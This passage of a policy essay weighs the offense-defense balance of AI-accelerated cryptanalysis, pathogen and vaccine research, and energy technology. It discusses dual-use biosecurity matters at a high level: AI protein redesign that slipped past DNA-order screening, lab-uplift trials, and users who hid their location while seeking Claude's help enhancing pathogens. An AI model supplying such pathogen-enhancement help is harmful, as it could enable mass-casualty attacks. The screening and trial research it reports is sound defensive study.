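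The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), points out that the world is already moving from RSA and elliptic curves to new systems, so now is the best time to find weaknesses in them. He allows for two exceptions: AI might undermine all the hard problems that cryptography relies on, or we might live in Minicrypt, a hypothetical world where one-way functions exist but public-key cryptography is impossible.

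On 6 November Google DeepMind shared two results on 1,024-bit RSA keys, an old size that modern systems rarely use. Its AI agents found them under human guidance, and two outside specialists, Nadia Heninger and Emmanuel Thomé, took part. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) gives the details.

Many signature standards add fixed data, called padding, to a message before signing it. DeepMind found that padding gives no protection against forgery if an attacker can get a device to sign chosen messages and controls about half or more of the signed block. In a simulation, the agents' program matched an earlier academic attack with 3.5 times less computing time. The program used less than a thousandth of the computing power needed to factor the key. For attackers who control less of the block, DeepMind estimates that another new method is about 1,600 times better than the best earlier one, but nobody has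 run that attack.

The other result concerns attacks on many keys at once. An attacker can do one large calculation that helps break every key of the same length, and the new method cuts the average computation needed to break each additional key by a factor of about 30.

These improvements are large, but longer keys can offset them. Adding 11 bits to a secret key is enough to offset a 1,600-fold improvement. DeepMind says that RSA keys of 2,048 bits or more remain safe.

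Defenders have also gained from AI. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how DeepMind's agents wrote over three million lines of computer-checked proof about the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal. Such proofs can rule out many mistakes in the design and the code, but they still have to assume that the underlying mathematical problems are hard.

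### The unnamed weaknesses

By late November there were rumors that an AI company had broken 2,048-bit RSA. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining the claim. On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use." The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

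On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had told the US government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed and no software patch can remove them. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics.

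Britain's NCSC learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels. On 3 December, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He also distinguished it from a theoretical quantum attack that Anthropic had published that week, which targeted the new standards.

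Neither the companies nor the governments have named the affected algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods. Whitehouse would not say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the research does not break 2,048-bit RSA. The official advice suggests that the problem lies in public-key systems, because the post-quantum standards replace those systems.

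It is also unclear whether the discoveries reduce the computation needed for an attack by a fixed factor or remove the gap between the computation needed to encrypt and to break the encryption. Governments are telling people to change systems, not just use longer keys, but they were already giving that advice because of quantum computers, so it may not be evidence that the discoveries are serious.

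The secrecy makes the claims hard to check. By contrast, Green (2026) explains in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* that anyone could run the HAWK attack on a weakened version of the scheme and see that it worked. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them talk. He cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already made AI companies stop cryptography research, a move he considers unwise and unlikely to work.

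Anthropic and OpenAI agree that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies have an obvious interest in saying so, but they found weaknesses separately, which supports the claim. The evidence would be stronger if they had found the same weaknesses, but they have not said whether they did.

### Replacing the standards

NIST invited proposals for post-quantum systems in 2016 and published its first three finished standards in 2024. Organizations must now find every place they use the old systems, including equipment nobody has touched for years. Both ends of a connection must support the new system before either can use it. The new keys and signatures are also larger. One common post-quantum public key takes 1,184 bytes, compared with 32 for the elliptic-curve key it replaces. The extra size can be a problem for a smart card, though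 not for a laptop.

Large companies that control their own systems can move faster. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their migrations forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NCSC has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse stressed that it was not optional. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, mostly because of automatic updates and large online services.

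The new standards could have weaknesses too, as SIKE did. One precaution is to combine an old algorithm with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. Another is to build systems that can change algorithms easily, which NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends because cryptography is now developing faster than usual. If AI keeps finding weaknesses, the time it takes to replace an algorithm may matter more than the strength of any one algorithm.

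### Messages already recorded

An attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a method exists. The defender therefore has to finish replacing the old system well before anyone can break it. By a rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca, the defender has a problem if the time needed to replace the encryption, plus the time the messages must stay secret, is longer than the time until an attack is possible.

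Suppose replacing the old encryption takes 5 years, messages must stay secret for 10, and an attack that breaks the old encryption arrives in year 12. Messages sent between years 2 and 5 become readable too soon. If AI brings the attack forward to year 6, the new encryption is still in place a year before it. But every message sent during the 5 years of replacement becomes readable too soon, along with any that the attacker recorded in the 4 years before.

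Signatures are less of a problem than secrets, because a forger who gains the ability in year 6 cannot send a false software update in year 3. A company that replaces its signatures before year 6 is largely safe. But no new standard protects a copy of secret data that an attacker already has. A company can replace a stolen password, but not a patient's medical history or the name of an informant.

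## Biotechnology for pathogens and for vaccines

Developers can patch a program, and standards agencies can replace a cipher. The closest equivalent for the human body is a vaccine, which takes far longer to test and deliver to billions of people than a software update. Faster biological research could help both vaccine developers and someone who wanted to start an epidemic, but their work differs, so the same tools may not save them the same amount of time.

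### What each side has to do

| Step | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and design | Needed | Needed, once someone has identified the disease |
| Laboratory work | Needed, in secret | Needed, with open help from other scientists |
| Tests in people | None | Trials with thousands of volunteers |
| Manufacture and delivery | Little, if the disease spreads by itself | Billions of doses, and people willing to take them |

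An attacker has less to do than a vaccine developer, but the work is still hard. Without tests, an attacker cannot know whether a weapon will work, and secrecy limits how many people they can ask for advice. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, yet its attempts at biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a lack of practical skill and good organization has limited bioweapons programs more than a lack of information or materials.

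### How long the Covid-19 vaccines took

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. The table follows the vaccine made by the US company Moderna.

| Stage | Date in 2020 | Days since the genome appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Design settled | 13 January | 2 |
| First volunteer injected | 16 March | 65 |
| Final trial begins | 27 July | 198 |
| US authorization | 18 December | 342 |

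A tool that designed vaccines instantly would have saved two days out of 342. Halving all the time before the first injection would have saved about a month.

Better computers could not have sped up the final trial much. Researchers gave about 30,000 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo, then waited for some of them to catch Covid-19 in their ordinary lives. By the first analysis, in November, 95 had fallen ill, 90 of them in the placebo group. Developers had saved time by overlapping stages, and governments had paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. Britain authorized a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, 326 days after the genome was published.

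Delivery took even longer. By the end of 2021, more than half of the world's people had received at least one dose, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had.

The two days of design depended on years of earlier research into related coronaviruses. Other diseases have been much harder. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but none has been approved yet. Design is a large part of the problem for diseases like HIV, and AI could save years.

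### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 the G7 countries backed a plan to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. Gregory Barnsley and colleagues estimated in 2024 that meeting this target for Covid-19 vaccines would have prevented about 8.3 million more deaths, mostly in lower-middle-income countries.

Progress on the 100 Days Mission has been slow. Health Policy Watch's *World is Unprepared for Next Global Pandemic* summarizes the mission's fourth annual report, from January 2025. Seven vaccines had entered phase 1 human trials, but only one had reached phase 3. Regulators had approved six new diagnostic tests and one treatment, but no new vaccines for the diseases on the mission's original priority list. Collin-Lefebvre's *Progressing the 100 Days Mission for greater global health security* quotes the report as finding "encouraging progress"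 but "significant work" still to do.

The fifth report, a year later, was gloomier. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) describes persistent weaknesses in detection, coordination and access during the 2025 outbreaks. According to Health Policy Watch's *geopolitical risk is undermining global pandemic preparedness*, the 100-day target is not possible in many areas because investment is falling and the work relies on a few funders. AI can do little to make up for lost funding.

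### Which steps AI shortens

AI has helped most with design. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes how researchers have designed proteins that attach to viruses, which could lead to new treatments and better detection. The same kind of tool could also help someone design a harmful protein.

*AI medicine breakthrough* (Words, 2026) reported in November 2026 that AI-designed viruses had been used to treat a patient for the first time. The patient had a life-threatening bacterial infection, and the viruses attack bacteria. How much the AI contributes to such designs is in dispute. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) argues that a well-known earlier model mostly produced variations on a virus it had already learned thoroughly in training.

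Laboratory work is changing more slowly. NTI's *Risky Business* predicts that automated laboratories could remove the need for years of hands-on training, and might allow fully automated research within a decade, but it identifies data as a bottleneck. An AI system also has to correctly interpret the failures and ambiguous images that routine experiments produce. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) tests this with 100 tasks. GPT-6 Astra did better than the company's earlier model, but still fell short in some areas.

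So AI speeds up the steps that both sides need, while those that only defenders need remain slow. In the earlier example of a harmful technology and its protection, the dangerous gap grew under these conditions. The outlook is better for defenders if attackers have their own laboratory bottleneck.

### Publishing knowledge that both sides can use

Scientists who discover something dangerous have to decide whether to publish it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine whether publication helps attackers or defenders more.

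Publication helps attackers only if they could not have made the discovery themselves but can apply it once they read it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone." Suppose that 100 groups want to misuse a result. Five could discover it alone, and another 15 could use it if they read about it, so publication adds 15 capable groups. If AI tutoring raised the number that could use the paper from 20 to 50, publication would add 45. A paper that was fairly safe when it was published in 2015 may therefore be less safe now, and nobody can withdraw it.

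Publication helps defenders if they did not already know about the danger, if it leads more people to work on a solution, if a good solution exists, and if they can get that solution to everyone who needs it.

Software fixes are usually quick, complete and easy to distribute. Attackers also have a good chance of finding a flaw on their own, so keeping it secret gives less protection. Both points support the custom of telling the developer about a flaw first and the public later.

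Shevlane and Dafoe warn against applying that custom to other fields. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, so learning how to make one may not help defenders stop it. They make the same point about nuclear weapons, where a design for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what rule they would want their whole field to follow, and disregard the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same result, because every laboratory could use that excuse. Their framework covers only security, so a paper that helps attackers more than defenders might still be worth publishing for its medical value.

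### Repairing the screening of DNA orders

Researchers often order custom DNA from companies that make it. Many of these companies use software to compare each order with known dangerous genes, and staff can then check the suspicious orders. The software looks largely for similar sequences, which became a problem when AI tools became able to redesign a protein so that its sequence was quite different but its function might be the same.

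In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested the screening software against this threat. Working entirely on computers, they used AI to generate tens of thousands of variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening tools, some of which missed many variants. The researchers worked with the suppliers to improve the tools, which then caught on average 97% of the variants most likely to keep their harmful function. The final paper appeared in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025).

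The project borrowed its method from computer security. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the team treated the weakness as a zero-day and delayed publication until companies had widely adopted the fixes. The most sensitive data and code are still not public, and scientists have to apply for them through a nonprofit, where a committee checks their identity and reasons for wanting access.

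This is a success for software-style disclosure in biology, but the flaw was in software, and a few suppliers could write the fix and send it to their customers. The case therefore supports Shevlane and Dafoe's view that disclosure works where a patch is cheap and easy to distribute. It gives no reason to expect disclosure to work for a newly discovered weakness in human immunity.

The study could not show how dangerous the missed designs were, because nobody made the proteins. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, the computer scientist Natalio Krasnogor points out that turning a design into a useful quantity of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Some of the designs might be impossible to make, but he still thinks the risk is serious.

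The repair also helps only where companies use the software. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) notes that most screening is voluntary and that standards vary. A bill in the US Senate, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would make screening mandatory. Cost need not be a great obstacle, since *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free automated system. The paper predicts that screening could keep dangerous DNA from most people for many years, but that advances in protein design will gradually weaken this protection. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes that software should instead predict what a sequence does, starting with toxins, the easiest case.

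### Whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory

AI models do very well on written biology tests, but a person who can get good answers from them may still be unable to carry out an experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the largest randomized trial of its kind. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. They were given eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, without a teacher, to attempt tasks that resembled stages of work with viruses. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best AI models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters.

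Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Other results were more favorable to AI. People who had it did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. They also got further through the work, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a tenfold improvement, but it can't rule out a doubling.

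So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so the results provide little evidence about whether a beginner could manage a whole project alone.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. In the original figures for one task, 56 people with AI seemed to have planned correctly, but only 12 of them (21%) succeeded at the bench. The notebooks showed that just 29 had used a workable plan, which raises the success rate to 41%, though those 29 may also have been the more careful participants. The AI had often given bad advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect.

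A related dispute concerns tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain from practice and find hard to write down. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, think it is a weaker barrier than many experts assume. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without a supervisor, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They argue that some forms of misuse would need only the basic skills. The trial is some evidence against this, since about 94% of beginners failed even in a well-stocked laboratory. But they had only eight weeks, and a determined person could take longer.

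### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters about the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median answers:

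| Assumption | Risk in the year |
|---|---|
| No particular assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a certain virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are mandatory screening of DNA customers and orders, and AI models that companies keep private and protect against misuse. The risk of an epidemic is a state risk, so it adds up over the years. At 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is about 3%, and at 1.5% it is about 14%.

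Most survey participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, before the institute published the results.

Forecasters and experts made the opposite mistake about practical work, overestimating how many beginners with AI would succeed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the trial with beginners. The median guess was that 27% of those with AI would finish, about five times the true figure. Virologists guessed 40% and general forecasters 16%. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 9 raised it and 30 did not change it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made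 beginners five times as likely to succeed.

Individual estimates varied widely around these medians. In the first round of this second survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. There is no record of similar epidemics to check these estimates against. They are most useful for comparing situations, and the comparison suggests that experts expect safeguards to remove most of the added danger.

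It is uncertain whether the safeguards would work as well in practice. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, observe that it is hard to design protections when nobody knows how some AI systems will behave. Companies already have to watch for people who hide their identities. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, cites five cases Anthropic disclosed in which users concealed their countries while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins.

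### Protection against an unknown disease

Developers cannot begin work on a vaccine until they know which pathogen it must protect against. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that societies should also build defenses that work against any pathogen. He recommends good protective equipment for essential workers and germicidal lights that disinfect indoor air. People can do the slow work of buying and installing these before an outbreak.

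Suppose each infected person infects three others. If cleaner air prevents half of these infections and respirators prevent half of the rest, the number falls to 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so each round of infections is smaller than the last and the epidemic dies out. The measures don't have to be perfect, and they don't depend on how the pathogen works. But if each person would otherwise infect ten others, the same measures reduce the number only to 2.5, and the epidemic keeps growing.

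Respirators are the cheaper part, at around $30 for a reusable half-face model. Equipping 50 million essential workers would cost about $1.5 billion, plus storage, spare filters and fitting. US workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted respirator cuts the wearer's exposure to airborne hazards to a tenth. But they protect only people who wear them properly, and hardly anyone wears one at home with their family.

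Cleaning indoor air takes less effort from people but costs more to install. Piers MacNaughton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that doubling the supply of outdoor air in US offices would cost less than $40 per person a year, though old buildings may need new equipment first. Far-ultraviolet lamps can kill germs while people are in the room. In a 2022 test by Ewan Eadie and colleagues, they reduced live airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by about 98%. The lamps are still expensive and produce some ozone, and their long-term safety has been studied less than their effect on germs.

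None of this equipment does much against diseases that spread through food, water or insects. But besides slowing an airborne pandemic, clean air reduces colds and flu, so a school or an employer has a reason to pay for the equipment even if no pandemic comes.

### Does faster biology do more harm than good?

People who think biology favors attackers emphasize that a disease can spread by itself, while a vaccine has to reach people one at a time. Defenders also cannot prepare a vaccine for every possible pathogen, so vaccines alone are unlikely to reach saturation. The losses are also irreversible, since a single successful attack could kill millions of people before a vaccine was widely available, even if the vaccine eventually stopped the disease.

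The opposing view is that faster biology saves many lives every year while adding a small risk. Tuberculosis, malaria and HIV together kill about 2.5 million people a year, and far more scientists are trying to prevent such deaths than there are people trying to cause an epidemic. Attackers also face the practical difficulties that stopped Aum Shinrikyo and most of the beginners in the trial.

Multiplying the added yearly risk of an epidemic by the deaths it would cause gives the number of lives that faster biology would have to save each year to break even. The table uses the institute's survey, in which the estimated added risk is 0.95 percentage points if AI lets half of non-experts make a virus, or 0.1 points with safeguards.

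| Deaths in the epidemic | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 950 | 100 |
| 15 million, about the toll of Covid-19 in 2020–21 | 142,500 | 15,000 |
| 150 million | 1,425,000 | 150,000 |

In the middle row, faster biology would have to prevent about 6% of deaths from the three diseases without safeguards, but only 0.6% with them. In the last row, it would have to prevent 57% without safeguards. The answer therefore depends heavily on how bad the worst epidemics could be, which is also what experts know least about. (Matt Clancy's estimate of the returns to science faces the same difficulty on a larger scale.)

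The benefits may also come later than the risks, because new medicines for natural diseases have to go through trials too. Speeding up design alone could raise the risk years before it saved many lives. Faster trials, more factories and better clinics would deliver those benefits sooner while giving an attacker very little help.

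## Energy tools that help fossil fuels and clean power alike

A company that burns coal or gas warms the climate as a side effect of selling energy, whereas in war, computer crime and biological attack, one side means to do harm. Fossil fuels and clean power compete in markets for customers, investors and researchers. When a tool makes both kinds of energy cheaper, its overall effect on the climate depends on how much more energy people use and which kind they buy.

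### Cheaper energy and the rebound in demand

Emissions from energy are the product of three numbers:

emissions = energy used × fossil share × emissions per unit of fossil energy

Suppose a tool cuts the cost of all energy by 10%, and people respond by using about 5% more. If fossil fuels keep a 60% share, emissions also rise by about 5%. To cancel the rise, the fossil share would have to fall to 60/1.05, or about 57%. (A switch from coal to gas could also cancel it, by lowering the third number.)

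Economists call the extra use a rebound. It can be direct, as when people heat more rooms because heating costs less, or indirect, as when they spend the savings on a flight. If demand rose by only 1%, a fossil share of 59.4% would be low enough.

Cutting the costs of clean and fossil energy by the same percentage gives buyers no reason to switch, because the ratio between the two prices stays the same. As in the ratio formula for a contest, each side's share is unchanged. But total energy use grows, so emissions rise.

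Clean energy would have to gain more from the tool than fossil fuels do to keep emissions level. How much more depends on how readily buyers switch between the two, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. In 2017 Chris Papageorgiou and colleagues estimated it at about 1.86 for clean and fossil electricity, which means that if clean power becomes 1% cheaper relative to fossil power, its relative sales rise by about 1.86%. At that elasticity, clean energy in the example would have to become about 17% cheaper while fossil fuels became 10% cheaper.

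Growing demand has absorbed a lot of clean power. African Eye Report's *Nature Warns AI Energy Demand Could Undermine Decarbonisation* summarizes an article by Diana Ürge-Vorsatz and Felix Creutzig, who find that wind and solar generation has quadrupled since the Paris Agreement of 2015, but power-sector emissions still rose by 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. People also use more electricity as they get richer, so the increase isn't purely a rebound effect.

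### Why research follows the larger sector

Costs also depend on what researchers choose to work on. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that can use clean or dirty inputs, where researchers work on whichever type they expect to be more profitable to improve. An improvement is worth more in a larger market. When clean and dirty energy are close substitutes, the more advanced one wins most of the market, so it attracts most of the researchers and becomes more advanced still. Economists call this theory directed technical change.

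Some of the same economists later applied the theory to American electricity. A simplified version of the rule in Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2024), in *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition*, is:

clean researchers / fossil researchers = (clean productivity / fossil productivity)^((ε − 1)/ψ)

ε is the elasticity of substitution, and ψ measures how much researchers in one field get in each other's way. With ε at 1.86 and ψ at 0.5, the exponent is about 1.7, so if fossil technology is twice as productive as clean technology, it attracts about 77% of the researchers. If ε were below 1, meaning that people needed both kinds of energy together, the exponent would be negative and research would go mainly to the sector that lagged behind.

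Doubling both sectors' productivity leaves the ratio between them unchanged. But if AI doubles the progress every researcher makes, the sector with more researchers pulls ahead twice as fast, and its growing lead attracts more researchers. An equal speed-up in research therefore favors whichever sector is already ahead, much as in the difference formula for a contest.

A government can change whether the clean or dirty sector leads. In the 2012 model, temporary carbon taxes and research subsidies are enough, because researchers prefer clean technology without further help once it is ahead. Delay makes the shift harder because clean technology falls further behind. The theory has some support in the data. *Green innovation and the transition toward a clean economy* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2023) reports that firms' choices between clean and dirty innovation depend on what they did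 before. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) explains that innovation also responds to fuel prices.

### Learning curves

A second force favors clean power even while it is behind. The cost of many manufactured products falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. That percentage is the learning rate:

cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)^n

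The learning rate for solar panels has been about 20% since the 1970s, so ten doublings cut the cost by about 89%. According to Electric Energy Online (2024), the International Energy Agency projects a rate of 15% for electric car batteries, which would cut their cost by about 80% after ten doublings. Some experts doubt that batteries can keep up this rate for decades.

Coal, oil and gas show no such steady fall. Their prices, adjusted for inflation, have swung up and down for more than a century. Drillers and miners do improve with practice, but they tend to use up the easiest deposits first. Doublings also come slowly in an old industry, because each one requires as much production as the industry's whole history so far. Solar generation grew from 30 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2010 to about 2,000 in 2024, which is six doublings in fourteen years. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.)

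Because of these two forces, similar advances can either raise or lower emissions. Say clean power costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour and fossil power costs 8, and the cost of clean power falls 20% each time its cumulative production doubles. One doubling would make their costs equal. A tool that cuts both costs by 10% lowers them to 9 and 7.2 cents, so clean power is still one doubling away. If cheaper energy makes people buy more of both, that doubling happens sooner, and emissions rise at first but then fall earlier than they would without the tool.

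If the tool cuts the cost of fossil power by 30% and of clean power by 10%, the costs become 5.6 and 9 cents. To match fossil power, clean power then needs just over two doublings of its cumulative production, which means more than quadrupling it. Meanwhile, buyers and researchers have less reason to choose clean power. Without subsidies like those that advanced solar power, the doublings might not happen.

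Cost declines also depend on continued research. Goksin Kavlak and colleagues estimated in 2018 that public and private research accounted for about 60% of the fall in solar panel costs from 1980 to 2012. If researchers leave the field, costs may fall more slowly.

### Shale gas

The American shale boom brought a quick gain but may bring a long-run loss. Horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid, let companies extract gas from shale. From 2007 to 2018, US shale gas production rose more than twelvefold, and total gas production rose by half. Power companies burned more gas and less coal. Gas emits about 0.43 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 1.0 for coal.

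Acemoglu and colleagues represent the boom as a doubling of productivity in gas extraction, because the cost of gas fuel relative to coal fell by half between 2006–10 and 2011–15. In their model, this immediately cuts emissions per unit of electricity by 11.5%, mostly because gas replaces coal, and raises electricity use by 8%, because power is cheaper. Total emissions fall by about 4.5% (0.885 × 1.08 ≈ 0.956), since the extra electricity use cancels more than half of the saving.

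These percentages come from a model, but studies of power plants have found effects in the same direction. Joseph Cullen and Erin Mansur estimated that the fall in gas prices from 2008 to 2012 cut emissions per unit of electricity by 10%. Extrapolating from another study gives a 4% cut.

The long-run effect is much less certain. Renewable energy's share of US patent applications fell from 1.9% in 2009 to 0.8% in 2016, and renewable patents declined similarly relative to fossil-fuel patents in Canada, France and Germany. To test whether cheap gas was responsible, Acemoglu and colleagues compared gas prices and patents in up to 32 countries from 1978 to 2016. A 1% rise in the gas price was associated with about 0.25% more green patents relative to fossil-fuel patents two years later.

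That relationship seems too weak to explain the whole decline. It implies that halving gas prices would lower the ratio of green to fossil-fuel patents by about 16%, but the US ratio fell 31%, from 1.47 to 1.02. The estimate excludes inventors' responses to worldwide price changes, so the true effect could be larger. But cheap Chinese solar panels may also have contributed, and inventors may have run short of easy ideas. The count also leaves out patents on batteries and power grids, where clean-energy researchers may have found better prospects.

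In the model, the loss of clean innovation eventually outweighs the early gain. US power-sector emissions are higher from about 2023 than they would have been without the boom, and the gap reaches 30–35% by 2100. Under the policies of 2006–20, the boom leads to what the economists call a fossil-fuel trap, in which research moves to fossil technology and the transition to clean power never happens.

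A permanent version of the clean-energy subsidies in the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act would avoid the trap but not the delay. (Congress cut many of those subsidies short in 2025.) Without the subsidies, the boom lowers welfare as much as a 1.5% fall in yearly consumption would. With them, the loss is equivalent to a fall of about 0.4%. The same boom would raise welfare under the best possible policy, which would include a carbon tax and a larger subsidy for green research than the country would have needed without the boom.

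The prediction for 2100 is quite uncertain. The main model treats emissions outside the US power sector as fixed, and it has no learning curve, so clean power improves only through research. Solar panels and batteries have kept getting cheaper since 2016, largely because of production in China, and American buyers benefit from that even if American inventors work on other things. The early fall in emissions and the decline in patents are better supported. How much cheap gas slowed clean power is still unclear.

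### What AI does for oil and gas

AI may help innovation in fossil and clean energy about equally. From 2013 to 2022, around 1% of energy patents mentioned AI, with similar shares for fossil and clean energy, according to the International Energy Agency's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*. If equal help favors whichever is already ahead, AI could favor clean energy in electricity, where renewables make up most of the world's new power capacity, and fossil fuels in aviation, where jet fuel has hardly any clean competition.

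Oil companies use AI to interpret underground surveys, choose where to drill and get more oil out of old fields. Estimates of the gain vary widely:

- Greenberg, in *AI Net Climate Impact Could Be More Negative Than We Thought*, gives the IEA's figures as 5% more recoverable reserves and 10% lower costs for deepwater drilling.
- Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could cut the cost of drilling new US wells by about 30% and raise recoverable US oil reserves by 8–20%, as reported in IET's *AI could drive more fossil fuel emissions than it avoids*.
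- The consultancy Wood Mackenzie believes AI could unlock an extra trillion barrels worldwide.

All of these are projections, but AAPG, an association of petroleum geologists, reports that the American producer Devon Energy cut drilling costs by 12% and the cost of preparing wells for production by 15%. Devon changed its well designs and fracturing methods at the same time, so AI's contribution is unknown.

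AI's effect on emissions from oil depends more on how far it lowers costs than on how many barrels it adds to reserves. Burning a trillion more barrels would release about 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly ten years of the world's energy emissions. But Wood Mackenzie's Andrew Latham told Axios, for *AI could unleash a trillion more barrels of oil* (2025), that the world already has enough oil to meet any likely demand for decades, so the new barrels might not affect emissions. He is right that companies will leave some oil in the ground anyway, but if AI makes the oil they do sell cheaper, people will buy more of it.

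*AI-Driven Productivity Gains Enable More CO₂ Emissions than They Avoid* (Will Alpine, Holly Alpine and colleagues, 2026) traces such price changes through a model of the world economy, raising productivity in both fossil fuels and renewables by various amounts. Public Citizen, an American campaign group, gives the result as a net increase of 0.47–1.8 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year, or 1.2–4.8% of energy emissions in 2024. Holly Alpine told Axios that, across the 64 scenarios, emissions fell only when AI did not raise fossil fuel productivity (*AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions*, 2026).

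The result depends heavily on the energy mix the model starts with. Fossil fuels supply over 80% of the world's primary energy, so a given percentage gain applies to far more fossil energy than clean energy. The model also leaves out breakthroughs that AI might bring in fusion or long-lasting energy storage. Michael Lazarus, who advised the researchers, said he did not know how anyone could predict those. The Alpines run a campaign against the use of AI in oil production, which is a reason to check their assumptions, but omitting breakthroughs nobody can estimate is defensible. Because of that omission, the model captures the rebound much better than it captures clean technology's capacity to improve.

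### What AI could save

Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, reach the opposite conclusion. They estimate that AI could cut emissions by 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in three sectors:

| Sector | Main change | Saving in 2035, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Solar and wind farms deliver up to 20% more usable electricity | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Better and cheaper alternative proteins | 0.9–3.0 |
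| Cars and other light vehicles | More shared travel and more electric vehicles | 0.5–0.6 |

The food estimate is the most speculative. At the top of the range, alternative proteins take 27–50% of the market, compared with 8–14% without AI, because AI helps companies match the taste, texture and price of meat and dairy.

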